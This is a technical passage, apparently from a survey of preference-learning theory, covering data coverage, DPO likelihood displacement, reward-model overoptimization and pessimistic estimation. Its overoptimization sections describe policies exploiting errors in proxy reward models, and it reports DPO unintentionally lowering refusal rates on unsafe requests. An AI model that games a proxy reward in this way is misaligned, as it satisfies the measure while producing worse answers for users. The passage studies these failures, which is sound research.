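Length also magnifies small differences between policies. Suppose a policy gives every token of a response 1.1 times its probability under the reference policy, for example 55% instead of 50%. The density ratio of the whole response is then $1.1^{200}\approx2\times10^8$ after 200 tokens and about $10^{41}$ after 1,000.

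Coverage is poor when the policy of interest gives some response much more often than the data distribution does. A tiny absolute probability is not itself a sign of poor coverage. If the policy chooses evenly between two tokens at each of 200 positions, every response has a probability of about $6\times10^{-61}$. If the data distribution does the same, every density ratio is 1 and coverage is perfect, even though a practical dataset would contain only a tiny fraction of the responses. If the policy instead always gave one of these responses, while the data distribution stayed the same, the ratio for that response would be $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$.

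However, perfect coverage does not make the rewards learnable. The error bound derived earlier depends on both the coverage coefficient and the size of the reward class, $\log|\mathcal R|$. If the learner stores a separate reward for each of $M$ responses and picks each from $K$ possible values, then $\log|\mathcal R|=M\log K$, so the number of comparisons needed grows with $M$ even when every ratio is 1. Only a reward class that shares information between responses avoids this growth.

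### Where preference pairs come from

Preference datasets typically contain only a few responses to each prompt. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected 63,967 prompts and had four models answer each one, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that included GPT-4, gpt-3.5-turbo and Bard as well as open models such as Llama 2. They also varied the system prompt by adding a randomly chosen principle, such as one about honesty or helpfulness. This produced 255,864 responses averaging 305 tokens, which GPT-4 then scored. A common version of the dataset, described in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), keeps one pair per prompt, with the highest-scoring response as the winner and a random one of the other three as the loser.

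A mixture of models covers its own members well. If each of 17 models $\pi_m$ writes a response with probability 1/17, then

$$\mu(y\mid x)=\frac1{17}\sum_{m=1}^{17}\pi_m(y\mid x)\ \ge\ \frac{\pi_m(y\mid x)}{17},$$

so no member's density ratio to the data distribution exceeds 17. GPT-4, with the same system prompts, is therefore a well-covered comparator, at least before anyone selects pairs by score. There is no such bound for a small model that a developer later trains on the data, because that model wrote none of the responses. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* notes that its lower bound for offline learning changes accordingly: if another language model wrote the responses, the coverage term must refer to that model instead of the starting policy.

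Newer recipes use larger pools and more extreme pairs. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses 30 models from 12 families, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) used a similar pool to build a fixed dataset for the larger of two open Swiss models. A judge model scored the responses, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt became a pair. *Olmo 3* (2025) uses no judge in its dataset for reasoning models, where the preferred response always comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion.

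The LLM-jp-4 recipe is closer to the textbook procedure. The supervised fine-tuned model serves as the reference policy and also generates four responses to each prompt, from which a judge picks the best and worst. Liu and colleagues kept a pair rated for helpfulness only if the best response scored above 6 out of 10 and beat the worst by at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Filters like these remove prompts that the model always answers well or always answers badly, which may be why one source of mathematics problems supplied 5,000 pairs at low reasoning effort but only 874 at high effort.

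| Dataset | Models that wrote the responses | Pairs kept | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, one-pair version (Cui and colleagues) | Four per prompt, from a pool of 17 | Best against a random other | About 61,100 training pairs |
| Apertus 1.5, fixed dataset (Xu and colleagues) | A pool of 24, with 0.5 to 675 billion parameters | Best against worst | 245,898 pairs |
| LLM-jp-4 8B (Liu and colleagues) | The fine-tuned model itself, four responses per prompt | Best against worst, after filtering | 154,561 pairs |
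| LLM-jp-4 32B (Liu and colleagues) | The fine-tuned model itself, four responses per prompt | Best against worst, after filtering | 144,131 pairs |

Several of the theorems assume independent draws from one distribution, but none of these datasets fits that assumption. UltraFeedback never compares two responses from the same model. Pairing best with worst leaves out middling responses and rarely compares two good ones directly, and the earlier calculation showed that ranking two good responses through a bad one takes many labels. This has not proved to be a problem in practice so far. Xu and colleagues chose this pairing because an earlier comparison of pairing strategies had found that it worked best.

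Always pairing a strong model with a weak one has a more peculiar effect. Call the two models $\pi_s$ and $\pi_w$. If responses $a$ and $b$ form a pair, the odds that $a$ is the winner are $\pi_s(a)\pi_w(b)$ to $\pi_s(b)\pi_w(a)$. The log-odds are therefore $r(a)-r(b)$ with

$$r(y)=\log\frac{\pi_s(y\mid x)}{\pi_w(y\mid x)}.$$

Without further filtering, such data fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, but the reward measures how characteristic a response is of the strong model. This may be a good proxy for quality, but it is unbounded. For responses of thousands of tokens, the reward can range over hundreds of units, and the sample-size bounds grow exponentially with that range.

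### Zeros from truncated sampling

A softmax gives every token a positive probability, but many samplers do not. Top-p sampling ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose total reaches $p$, sets the rest to zero and rescales the kept probabilities. If four tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 6% and 4%, top-p sampling at 0.95 keeps the first three and discards the fourth. Any response that uses a token at a position where the sampler discards it has a probability of exactly zero.

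Liu and colleagues sampled at $p=0.95$ but used the untruncated model as the DPO reference. Let $s_j\ge0.95$ be the probability that the model gives to the kept tokens at position $j$. The data distribution is then

$$\mu(y\mid x)=\prod_j\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x,y_{<j})}{s_j}$$

for responses made only of kept tokens, and zero for all others. The DPO loss is still well defined, because the reference policy gives every sampled response positive probability. But the support of $\mu$ no longer contains the support of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which recovering the optimal policy requires when rewards are unrestricted. Even the unchanged reference policy has an infinite density ratio to the data.

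The missing responses can hold most of the reference policy's probability. If the discarded tokens hold 1% of the probability at every position, only 13% of the untruncated model's 200-token responses contain none of them, and only 0.004% of its 1,000-token responses. $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\mu)$ is infinite because of the missing responses, but $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is at most $-200\log0.95\approx10$ nats for 200 tokens.

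The harm from truncation depends on how people use the trained model. Unlikely tokens are often poor ones, and a comparator that samples from the reference policy with the same truncation has a density ratio of 1. Truncating the trained model in the same way does not fully prevent the problem, because training changes the token probabilities and can bring a previously discarded token into the kept set. Developers can avoid these zero probabilities by not truncating. In a later stage of training, Xu and colleagues sampled responses from their own models without top-p or top-k limits.

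### The coverage profile

The worst-case ratios are so large partly because they count any departure from the data, however rare, at its full size. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, instead ask how often a policy departs from the data by more than a given factor. The coverage profile of a distribution $q$ for a policy $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,q)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\ge N\right].$$

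Lower values mean better coverage. In the earlier example, a policy moved 1% of its probability to a response with reference probability $e^{-500}$. Its average density ratio had more than 200 digits, but its profile is only 0.01 at $N=2$ and stays there until $N$ exceeds $0.01\,e^{500}$.

The profile also gives a more useful change of measure. Suppose no reward error exceeds $B$, and the root-mean-square error under the data distribution is $\epsilon$. Applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the responses with ratios below $N$ and the bound $B$ to the others gives

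$$\big|\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[e(y)]\big|\le\epsilon\sqrt N+B\,\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\mu).$$

With $\epsilon=0.01$, $B=4$ and $N=2$, the bound for the policy in the example is 0.054, while the version based on the average ratio gives a number with more than 100 digits. The first bound still applies to only one policy at a time, so a guarantee for training requires a good profile for both the learned policy and the comparator.

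Chen and colleagues developed the profile to study best-of-N sampling, which draws $N$ responses from a model and returns the one with the highest reward. If a comparator gives a response 100 times as often as the model does, the model needs roughly 100 times as many draws to find it. They prove that if the true reward is between 0 and 1, $\mathrm{Cov}_M\le\frac12$ and $N\ge2M\log(1/\varepsilon)$, best-of-N sampling falls short of the comparator's average reward by at most $\mathrm{Cov}_M+\varepsilon$. For example, if 5% of the comparator's responses have a ratio of 100 or more, 922 draws are enough to come within 0.06 of that average. They also prove that for any model and comparator there is a reward function on which $N$ draws fall short by at least $\frac12\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$. Both results assume that the sampler can evaluate the true reward, which a reward model fitted to comparisons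 only approximates.

For problems with a checkable answer, comparing full responses can be too strict. Suppose a comparator always writes the same proof, while the model reaches the same answer through a million equally likely wordings. The ratio for the response is a million, but the ratio for the answer is 1. Chen and colleagues define an answer-level profile for such cases. It satisfies $\mathrm{Cov}^{\text{ans}}_N\le2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{N/2}$, so it can be far better than the ordinary profile and is never much worse. They state that it never exceeds the ordinary profile, but this is not quite right at a fixed $N$, because the ratio for an answer averages over its wordings and can exceed the ratio of some of them.

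### Sequence length and KL divergence

A bound on the KL divergence also bounds the profile. For $N>e$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,q)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,q)}{\log N-1}.$$

Chen and colleagues show that some pairs of distributions come close to this bound, but it is usually loose for long text. The KL divergence of a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so it tends to grow in proportion to length. The policy that multiplies each token's probability by 1.1 has a divergence of 19 nats after 200 tokens. The bound then requires $N\approx10^{83}$ to guarantee a profile of at most 10%, although no ratio exceeds $2\times10^8$.

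This growth is sometimes unavoidable. Chen and colleagues construct a one-parameter family of models in which any method that learns from $n$ responses of $H$ tokens and returns a member of the family can return one whose divergence from the data distribution is at least $H/(4n)$. The profile depends less on length in the same kind of family. If the family contains the data distribution and its log-probabilities are linear in a fixed number of features, maximum likelihood reduces the profile at a rate of about $1/n$, with length entering only through logarithms.

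The two measures can differ greatly even when there are only two possible responses. If one response has probability 0.0005 under the data distribution, a sample of 1,000 responses misses it 61% of the time, and maximum likelihood then gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence from the data distribution to the fitted model is infinite, but the profile is 0.0005 for large $N$, because only that fraction of responses is missing. The general proof uses the fact that giving a training example $N$ times too little probability lowers a model's log-likelihood by $\log N$, so a model that does this for many examples is unlikely to be the best fit.

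When the number of features is unlimited, Chen and colleagues replace the length with what they call the inherent variance, which measures how much the features of the next token vary given the preceding text. Most tokens in ordinary text are nearly determined by the text before them, so the inherent variance can be much smaller than the length, although in the worst case it still grows in proportion to length. The predictability of most tokens also weakens the compounding argument. If only 20 of the 200 tokens leave room for choice and the ratio is 1.1 on each of those, the ratio for the response is 6.7.

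Chen and colleagues tested these ideas by training small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each prompt listed the edges of a layered graph and gave a start and an end node, and each response was a path between those nodes. In the first experiment, every graph had four valid paths, and a parity rule determined which one appeared in the data. The opposite rule applied in 10% of prompts, and the model could not learn to identify these prompts. During fine-tuning, the KL divergence fell steadily, while the coverage profile improved at first and then worsened. For large $N$, the coverage profile better predicted whether any of $N$ sampled paths would be correct.

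A simplified version explains the reversal. A model that gives each rule's path a probability of 50% has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats and a ratio of 2 on every prompt, so $\mathrm{Cov}_4=0$. A model that gives the common rule's path a probability of 90% has a lower divergence of 0.33 nats, but its ratio is 10 on the less common prompts, so $\mathrm{Cov}_4$ rises to 10%. Training on likelihood favors the second model, although the first is more likely to find the correct path on every prompt within a few draws.

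The second experiment varied the number of intermediate layers from 8 to 24. An easy task made up 94% of the prompts, and the model could not learn the other 6% from the available data. The KL divergence at the end of training grew linearly with path length, but the profile did not change. On most of the hard prompts, the model had to guess at half of the layers, so longer paths increased the divergence without increasing the share of prompts affected. Both tasks were designed to separate the two measures, so the results show that the difference can arise in trained networks, but not how large it is for models that write ordinary prose.

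### Unseen responses with familiar features

Shared features can make up even for density ratios that compound with length. Suppose a response consists of 100 independent choices between two options, and the data distribution makes all of them at random. A policy that always gives the same response has a density ratio of $2^{100}$, about $10^{30}$. Now let the reward be a sum of 100 terms, one for each choice. Coding the options as $-1$ and $1$ makes the feature covariance the identity matrix, and the feature coefficient from the earlier formula becomes

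$$\bar\phi_\pi^\top\Sigma_\mu^{-1}\bar\phi_\pi=100.$$

The learner has only 100 weights to estimate, and the comparisons inform all of them.

This advantage shrinks as the reward becomes more complicated. If every pair of choices can also interact, as when two sentences contradict each other, there are 4,950 more features and the coefficient rises to 5,050. If all combinations matter, the coefficient reaches $2^{100}$ again (counting the constant). Coverage of text therefore depends as much on how simple the true reward is in the network's learned features as on the data.

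Results from Cui and colleagues give some idea of how far real reward models extrapolate. A 13-billion-parameter model trained only on UltraFeedback agreed with human labels on 65% to 68% of pairs in four other datasets, where chance would be 50%. Cui and colleagues then added training data from three of those four datasets.

| Test dataset | Trained on UltraFeedback alone | Trained on UltraFeedback and other datasets | Own training data added? |
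|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 66.7% | 71.0% | Yes |
| OpenAI summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% | Yes |
| Stanford SHP | 68.4% | 73.7% | Yes |
| OpenAI WebGPT | 65.1% | 65.2% | No |

Shared features clearly give the model some information about new responses, but its accuracy rose only on the datasets whose own comparisons were added to the training data. Coverage is probably only part of the reason. UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4 and the test labels came from people, so the added data also taught the model what each group of labelers preferred.

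### Whether coverage can be measured

Computing a density ratio requires the probability of a response under the data distribution, but a dataset contains only the response. Chen and colleagues point out that, for this reason, neither the KL divergence nor the coverage profile can in general be estimated from samples. A developer can estimate the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the data. This is an upper bound on the divergence of the model from the data distribution, but it also includes the unpredictability of the data.

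Coverage is easier to measure when the developer has the model that wrote the data. With the LLM-jp-4 recipe, for example, one could sample responses from the trained model, compute the probability of each under both models, correct for top-p truncation and count how often the density ratio exceeds $N$. A thousand samples would estimate a coverage profile of 5% with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The average density ratio would be much harder to estimate, since a single rare response can dominate it. This procedure can measure coverage of a policy the developer already has, but not of the unknown optimal policy.

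Coverage is harder to measure when responses come from a mixture of models. If all the models are open, one could average each response's probability across them, though this would take a lot of computation. This is not possible for UltraFeedback because its pool includes proprietary models. Barla and colleagues designed their method to avoid this problem. Selecting pairs by score also affects coverage. If the pair consists of the best and worst of several responses, a middling response can be common in the pool but almost absent from the comparisons, so the pool's probabilities overstate how well the data cover it.

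A developer who only needs to choose between checkpoints of a model can use a proxy proposed by Chen and colleagues. It is a tournament that compares each candidate with every other, using the rivals in place of the unknown data distribution. For each rival, the developer finds the share of observed responses to which the rival gives at least $N$ times as much probability as the candidate does. The largest of these shares is the candidate's score, and the developer picks the candidate with the lowest score. In the first graph experiment, this procedure selected better checkpoints for repeated sampling than the KL divergence did. Because the score only compares candidates with each other, it cannot detect responses that all of them cover badly.

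Developers can compute the connectivity measure of Pukdee and colleagues without knowing the response probabilities, so they can use it on data from any source, including proprietary models. But it measures how far a given model class can extrapolate, and the result depends on that class and on the test responses.

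## What training does to responses the data leave out

The DPO loss can fall while both responses in a pair become less likely. Probabilities sum to 1, so other responses then become more likely, and almost none of them appear in the dataset. Which responses gain probability depends on the loss and the network.

Suppose the reference policy gives the winner and the loser 10% each and all responses outside the comparison 80% together. A policy that gives them 18.2%, 1.8% and 80% has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 5%, 0.5% and 94.5%, because the winner is ten times as likely as the loser in both. The second policy halves the winner's probability from 10% to 5%.

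### How one comparison moves other responses

In a softmax with a separate score for each response, a gradient step on one comparison raises the winner's score, lowers the loser's by the same amount and leaves all other scores unchanged. The winner's probability always rises. The probabilities of uncompared responses change only through normalization, all by the same factor. They rise slightly if the loser was more likely than the winner, and otherwise fall.

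A neural network shares its parameters across responses. In a simple version, each response has a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$ and a score $w^\top\phi(y)$, and training changes only $w$. A step on one comparison then changes the score of any response $z$, compared or not, by

$$\Delta s(z)=\eta\,\phi(z)^\top\big(\phi(y_w)-\phi(y_l)\big),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. The winner's own score changes by $\eta\big(\|\phi(y_w)\|^2-\phi(y_w)^\top\phi(y_l)\big)$. This is small when the two responses have similar features and can be negative, while a third response may gain much more.

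### One set of comparisons, two outcomes

Song and colleagues illustrate this with three responses whose features are $(1,0)$, $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ and $(0,1)$. One can think of the features as brevity and detail, and of the responses as short, medium and long. The reference policy gives each a third of the probability, but the data compare only the short and medium ones. Let the true reward weights be $(1,10)$, so the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. (Song and colleagues print the weights as $(10,1)$, but this would make the unseen response the worst, and the result they describe needs the reverse order.)

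Labelers prefer the medium response to the short one 98.9% of the time. Subtracting the short response's features from the medium one's gives $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, so each step lowers the short response's score, raises the long one's by the same amount and leaves the medium one's unchanged. With unlimited data and $\beta=1$, training converges when the medium response's score is 4.5 above the short one's and the long response's score is 4.5 above the medium one's. The policy then gives the long response 98.9% of the time, the medium one 1.1% and the short one 0.01%. Both compared responses have lost nearly all their probability, and the average reward has risen from 5.5 to 9.9.

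Now suppose the long response rambles and its true reward is 0. Nobody compared it, so the data, the loss and the trained policy are the same as before, but the average reward falls from 2.17 to 0.06.

Two different faults could produce this result. If the model has only the two features, the model class is too narrow, because no choice of weights gives rewards of 1, 5.5 and 0. If the model also has a third feature, rambling, that is present only in the long response, the fault is a failure of coverage. A weight of $-10$ on rambling would fit the true rewards exactly, but no comparison provides any information about that weight, so training leaves it at its starting value of zero.

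More comparisons would distinguish the two. If labelers compared all three pairs equally often, the model with three features would learn the true rewards and give the medium response 98.5% of the time. The model with two features would give the short, medium and long responses 44%, 32% and 23% of the time. It would no longer collapse onto the worst response but still wouldn't favor the best one.

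Extrapolation is therefore reliable when the true reward is linear in the features and the comparisons vary in every feature direction that separates the unseen response from the others. Positive probability under the reference policy does not help, since all three responses have it in every version of the example.

Song and colleagues also simulated 100 responses with 16 features and collected 10,000 comparisons among the first 50, whose features spanned the whole space. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was not in the data, while the preferred responses became less likely. They then gave each of 500 responses its own independent reward and compared only half of them. DPO increased the average probability of the uncompared half, although nothing in the data supported this. Separate scores alone cannot explain the increase, because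 plain gradient descent from a uniform start raises and lowers the compared scores by equal amounts. This can only increase their total weight ($e^1+e^{-1}\approx3.1$, up from 2), which lowers the probability of the uncompared half. The increase must therefore depend on something else, such as the starting point or the optimizer.

### Likelihood displacement

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the winning responses while the preference loss also falls. They call it benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the winners, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

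Some decrease in the probability of winning responses is normal. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) point out that if the reference policy closely imitates the winning responses, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over them is about $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which is never positive. Song and colleagues object that the reference policy usually resembles winners and losers alike, so the formula applies to the average over both, and a fall in the losers' probability can account for the whole decrease.

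Razin and colleagues looked for displacement in the simplest setting they could find. They trained three models with DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the average probability of the preferred token before training and at its lowest point.

| Model | Preference | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
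| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% → 3% | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% → 39% | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% → 44% | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% → 1% | Another spelling of "No", but also "Yes" |

The explanation has the same form as the three-response example, with the network's output vector for each token in place of $\phi$. "No" and "Never" have similar vectors, so the difference between them may have little to do with the vector for "No" and may align with the vector for "Yes".

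For longer responses, let $H(y)$ be the sum of the network's internal vectors at each position. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=H(y_w)^\top H(y_l)-\|H(y_w)\|^2.$$

The CHES score is the change in the winner's own score from the earlier formula, with the sign reversed and the step size left out. When models were trained on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different CHES scores, the winners lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

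Training a model to refuse unsafe requests can make it refuse less often. For each request, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from the model and preferred refusals to compliance. DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Sampling from the reference policy is the standard way to get good coverage, but two samples per prompt are very few. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so only a minority of the pairs could include both a refusal and a compliant response. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate. Adding a supervised term that rewards imitating the preferred responses also prevented the drop, but raised the refusal rate less.

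Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a related "squeezing effect", in which running DPO for too long on responses from another source makes even the desired ones less likely. Once the winning and losing responses diverge, training lowers the probability of the loser's next token in a context that the winner never reaches. In a softmax over tokens, reducing the log-probability of one token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and a large step penalizes the third, the probabilities become about 83%, 14% and 2%, so the second token also loses probability although nobody judged it. In an image-captioning test in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), plain DPO often gave the top token more than 80% of the probability, while a version that downweighted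 easy losing responses kept it at 50–60%.

Displacement remains an active problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) links it to pairs whose responses are similar or whose preference signal is weak. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) combines DPO with a supervised term and finds that the winners' implicit reward stays within 0.08 of zero while the losers' falls to $-14.2$. The supervised term seems to have kept the winners' reward from falling, but almost all of the learned gap still comes from pushing the losers down.

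### How sampling affects the updates

Which responses developers sample also determines how strongly DPO updates each one. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that a response's implicit reward rises when the response wins more often than the current implicit rewards predict. Before training, the predicted win rate is 50%, so the implicit reward of any response that wins more than half of its comparisons rises at first. The size of the update is proportional to the gap between the actual and predicted win rates and to how often the response appears, so the implicit reward of an excellent response rises slowly if the response is rare in the data.

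Their theorem also states that responses outside the data keep exactly the same probability. The derivation treats each response as if it had its own parameter and ignores normalization, so it shows only that the scores of these responses stay the same. Their probabilities can still change. For example, if the winner has 10%, the loser 30% and uncompared responses 60%, raising the winner's score by 0.1 and lowering the loser's by 0.1 increases the uncompared share to 61%.

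Kim and colleagues tested the effect of shared parameters by taking single gradient steps. A step on one pair raised the probability of the winner and of a response similar in meaning to it, lowered the loser's probability, and hardly changed unrelated responses. After a step on the whole dataset, many winners lost probability. Overtraining cannot explain a drop after one step, so Kim and colleagues attribute it to interference between related responses. Razin and colleagues' single-prompt runs show that winners can lose probability without interference between pairs, at least when training continues for longer.

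To study response quality separately, Kim and colleagues analyzed a model whose response is a single number and whose reward falls with the square of the distance from a target. They replaced one response in each pair with the best of $K$ samples. When the policy's average is three standard deviations from the target and $K$ is large, the loss becomes about five times as curved, which helps training find the target. Near the target, the curvature is at most three quarters of its original value, so better samples help most when the policy is still far away.

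One experiment on an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model replaced the preferred responses in UltraFeedback with the reference model's own best samples, as scored by a reward model. The resulting policy beat one trained on the original data 52.7% of the time after one round and 58.6% after a second. The replacement changed both the quality of the preferred responses and the distribution they came from, so the gain cannot be attributed to either change alone.

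### Overoptimization

Displacement concerns the probabilities of compared responses. Overoptimization concerns the quality of whatever the policy produces. The standard experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of human labelers and defined true quality. Smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from its comparisons. Gao and colleagues then optimized GPT-3 policies against the proxies. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}$, the gold score followed

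$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

with different constants $a$ and $b$ for each method. The best-of-$n$ formula, which they chose using data up to $n=1{,}000$, correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

Random errors in the proxy are not enough to explain the fall. If the proxy equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, the gold score rises by half as much as the proxy score and never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, although errors with a different distribution could also cause a decline. Larger proxies trained on the same 90,000 comparisons had a smaller $b$. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty acted like early stopping and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence,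 though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on training settings.

In 2024, Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a similar method with a hinge loss) at seven values of $\beta$. With a weak penalty, the win rate (the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own) often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, too early for repeated training on the same pairs to be the cause. IPO was less affected, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. For a given model size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy of the implicit reward predicted the win rate, so a developer tracking only those two measures would have missed the peak.

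They also trained a small recurrent network on a single comparison between two paths through a tree with three choices at each step. All three methods moved probability from both compared paths to paths outside the data, so this effect does not require a large or pretrained model.

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias published a larger version of the reward-model experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons of responses from one reference model, and tested them on 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that best-of-$N$ sampling reached grew very slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$ for $M$ comparisons. Multiplying the data by 500 raised $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

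Their theorem derives this rate from coverage. Suppose rewards are independent normal draws with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses suit a given prompt. An uncompared response is then worth only the average, and $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, so a policy within KL divergence $K$ of the reference gains at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

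The theorem allows no generalization to uncompared responses, but every test prompt in the experiment was new, so the experiment depended on such generalization. The close fit is therefore better evidence for the growth rate than for the explanation. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ also fitted almost as well. Aouad and colleagues trained no policies, so their results do not update the 2024 curves for DPO.

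### Telling the causes apart

Missing coverage, a narrow model class, noisy labels, a flawed standard of quality and poor optimization can all produce a policy that scores well in training but answers badly. Separating these causes requires changing one while holding the others fixed.

| Possible cause | Informative test | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Missing coverage | Compare the responses the trained policy now produces, with the same labeler, model and number of labels | Would repair the three-feature example but not the two-feature one |
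| Narrow model class | Train a larger model on the same comparisons | Larger proxies overoptimized less (Gao and colleagues) |
| Label noise | Relabel the same pairs without noise | The growth with data looked similar when noise changed 33.6% of labels (Aouad and colleagues) |
| Labels that miss what people want | Have people judge the final responses independently of the labeler | Excluded by design when a gold model defines quality |
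| Optimization | Keep the data and loss, but change the optimizer or stopping point | Early stopping helped DPO (Rafailov and colleagues) |

The effects of coverage and optimization are the hardest to separate. When the data don't determine how a policy should treat a response, many policies fit equally well, and the optimizer and the network's features determine which one training finds. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes the squeezing effect to steps that grow fastest where the loss is most curved, and proposes a different optimizer to counter it. If the new optimizer reduces the effect on the same data, the original one contributed to it, but better data might also have prevented it.

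Adding data also reduces the effect of noise, so it doesn't isolate the effect of coverage either. Aouad and colleagues added comparisons by adding prompts, which changed both at once. Razin and colleagues avoided this problem by varying which pairs the model saw while keeping their number fixed at 512. They showed that the choice of pairs matters, but they varied the similarity within each pair, not how well the data covered the responses that the trained policy went on to produce.

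## Pessimism through confidence bounds

A policy trained on a fitted reward favors responses that the reward model overrates, and the largest overestimates tend to be for responses with little data. Pessimism counters this by ranking responses by a lower bound on their reward instead of the estimate. In the simplest case, people rate a handful of responses one at a time.

### Choosing among unequally sampled responses

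Suppose a prompt has 21 possible responses, and labelers either approve or reject each one they rate. They approve of response A 70% of the time and have rated it 1,000 times. They approve of each of the other 20 only 40% of the time and have rated each one twice. There is a 97% chance that at least one of the 20 was approved both times. That response's estimated approval rate is then 100%, so a learner that picks the highest estimate returns a response that labelers approve of only 40% of the time, and more ratings of A would not prevent this.

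A pessimistic learner subtracts a margin of error first. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 95%, every estimate $\hat r(y)$ is within

$$b(y)=\sqrt{\frac{\log(2\cdot21/0.05)}{2N(y)}}$$

of the true rate $r^*(y)$, where $N(y)$ is the number of ratings. The margin is 0.06 for A and 1.30 for the others. A's lower bound is about 0.64, while no other response can have a lower bound above −0.30, so the learner picks A.

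The general guarantee takes one line. Let $\hat y$ be the response with the highest lower bound and $c$ any comparator. If all the margins hold, then

$$r^*(\hat y)\ \ge\ \hat r(\hat y)-b(\hat y)\ \ge\ \hat r(c)-b(c)\ \ge\ r^*(c)-2b(c).$$

The loss is at most $2b(c)$, which doesn't depend on the uncertainty about the chosen response. For a learner that picks the response with the highest estimate, the same reasoning gives a bound of $b(c)+b(\hat y)$. With A as the comparator, the two bounds are 0.12 and 1.36. The second is useless when rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. The policy that always answers $c$ has a coverage coefficient of $C=1/\mu(c)$, and $N(c)$ is about $n\mu(c)$ for $n$ ratings, so the pessimistic bound is of order $\sqrt{C/n}$.

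The drawback is that the learner ignores good responses it has hardly seen. Even if labelers would approve of one of the 20 rare responses 95% of the time, the learner still picks A. Two ratings are too few to justify picking that response instead, because about three of the other 19 will also have two approvals by luck.

When every response has the same number of ratings, all the margins are equal, so pessimism changes nothing. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di et al., 2026) proves that picking the response with the highest average is then optimal up to logarithmic factors. Pessimism helps only when the data cover some responses much better than others.

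### Comparisons with linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues extend this reasoning to comparisons. They assume that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the reward is exactly $\theta^\top\phi(y)$ for known, fixed features. Their method, pessimistic maximum likelihood, first fits $\hat\theta$ in the usual way and then measures how much the comparisons vary in each direction of feature space:

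$$\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\phi(y_i)-\phi(y_i')\big)\big(\phi(y_i)-\phi(y_i')\big)^\top.$$

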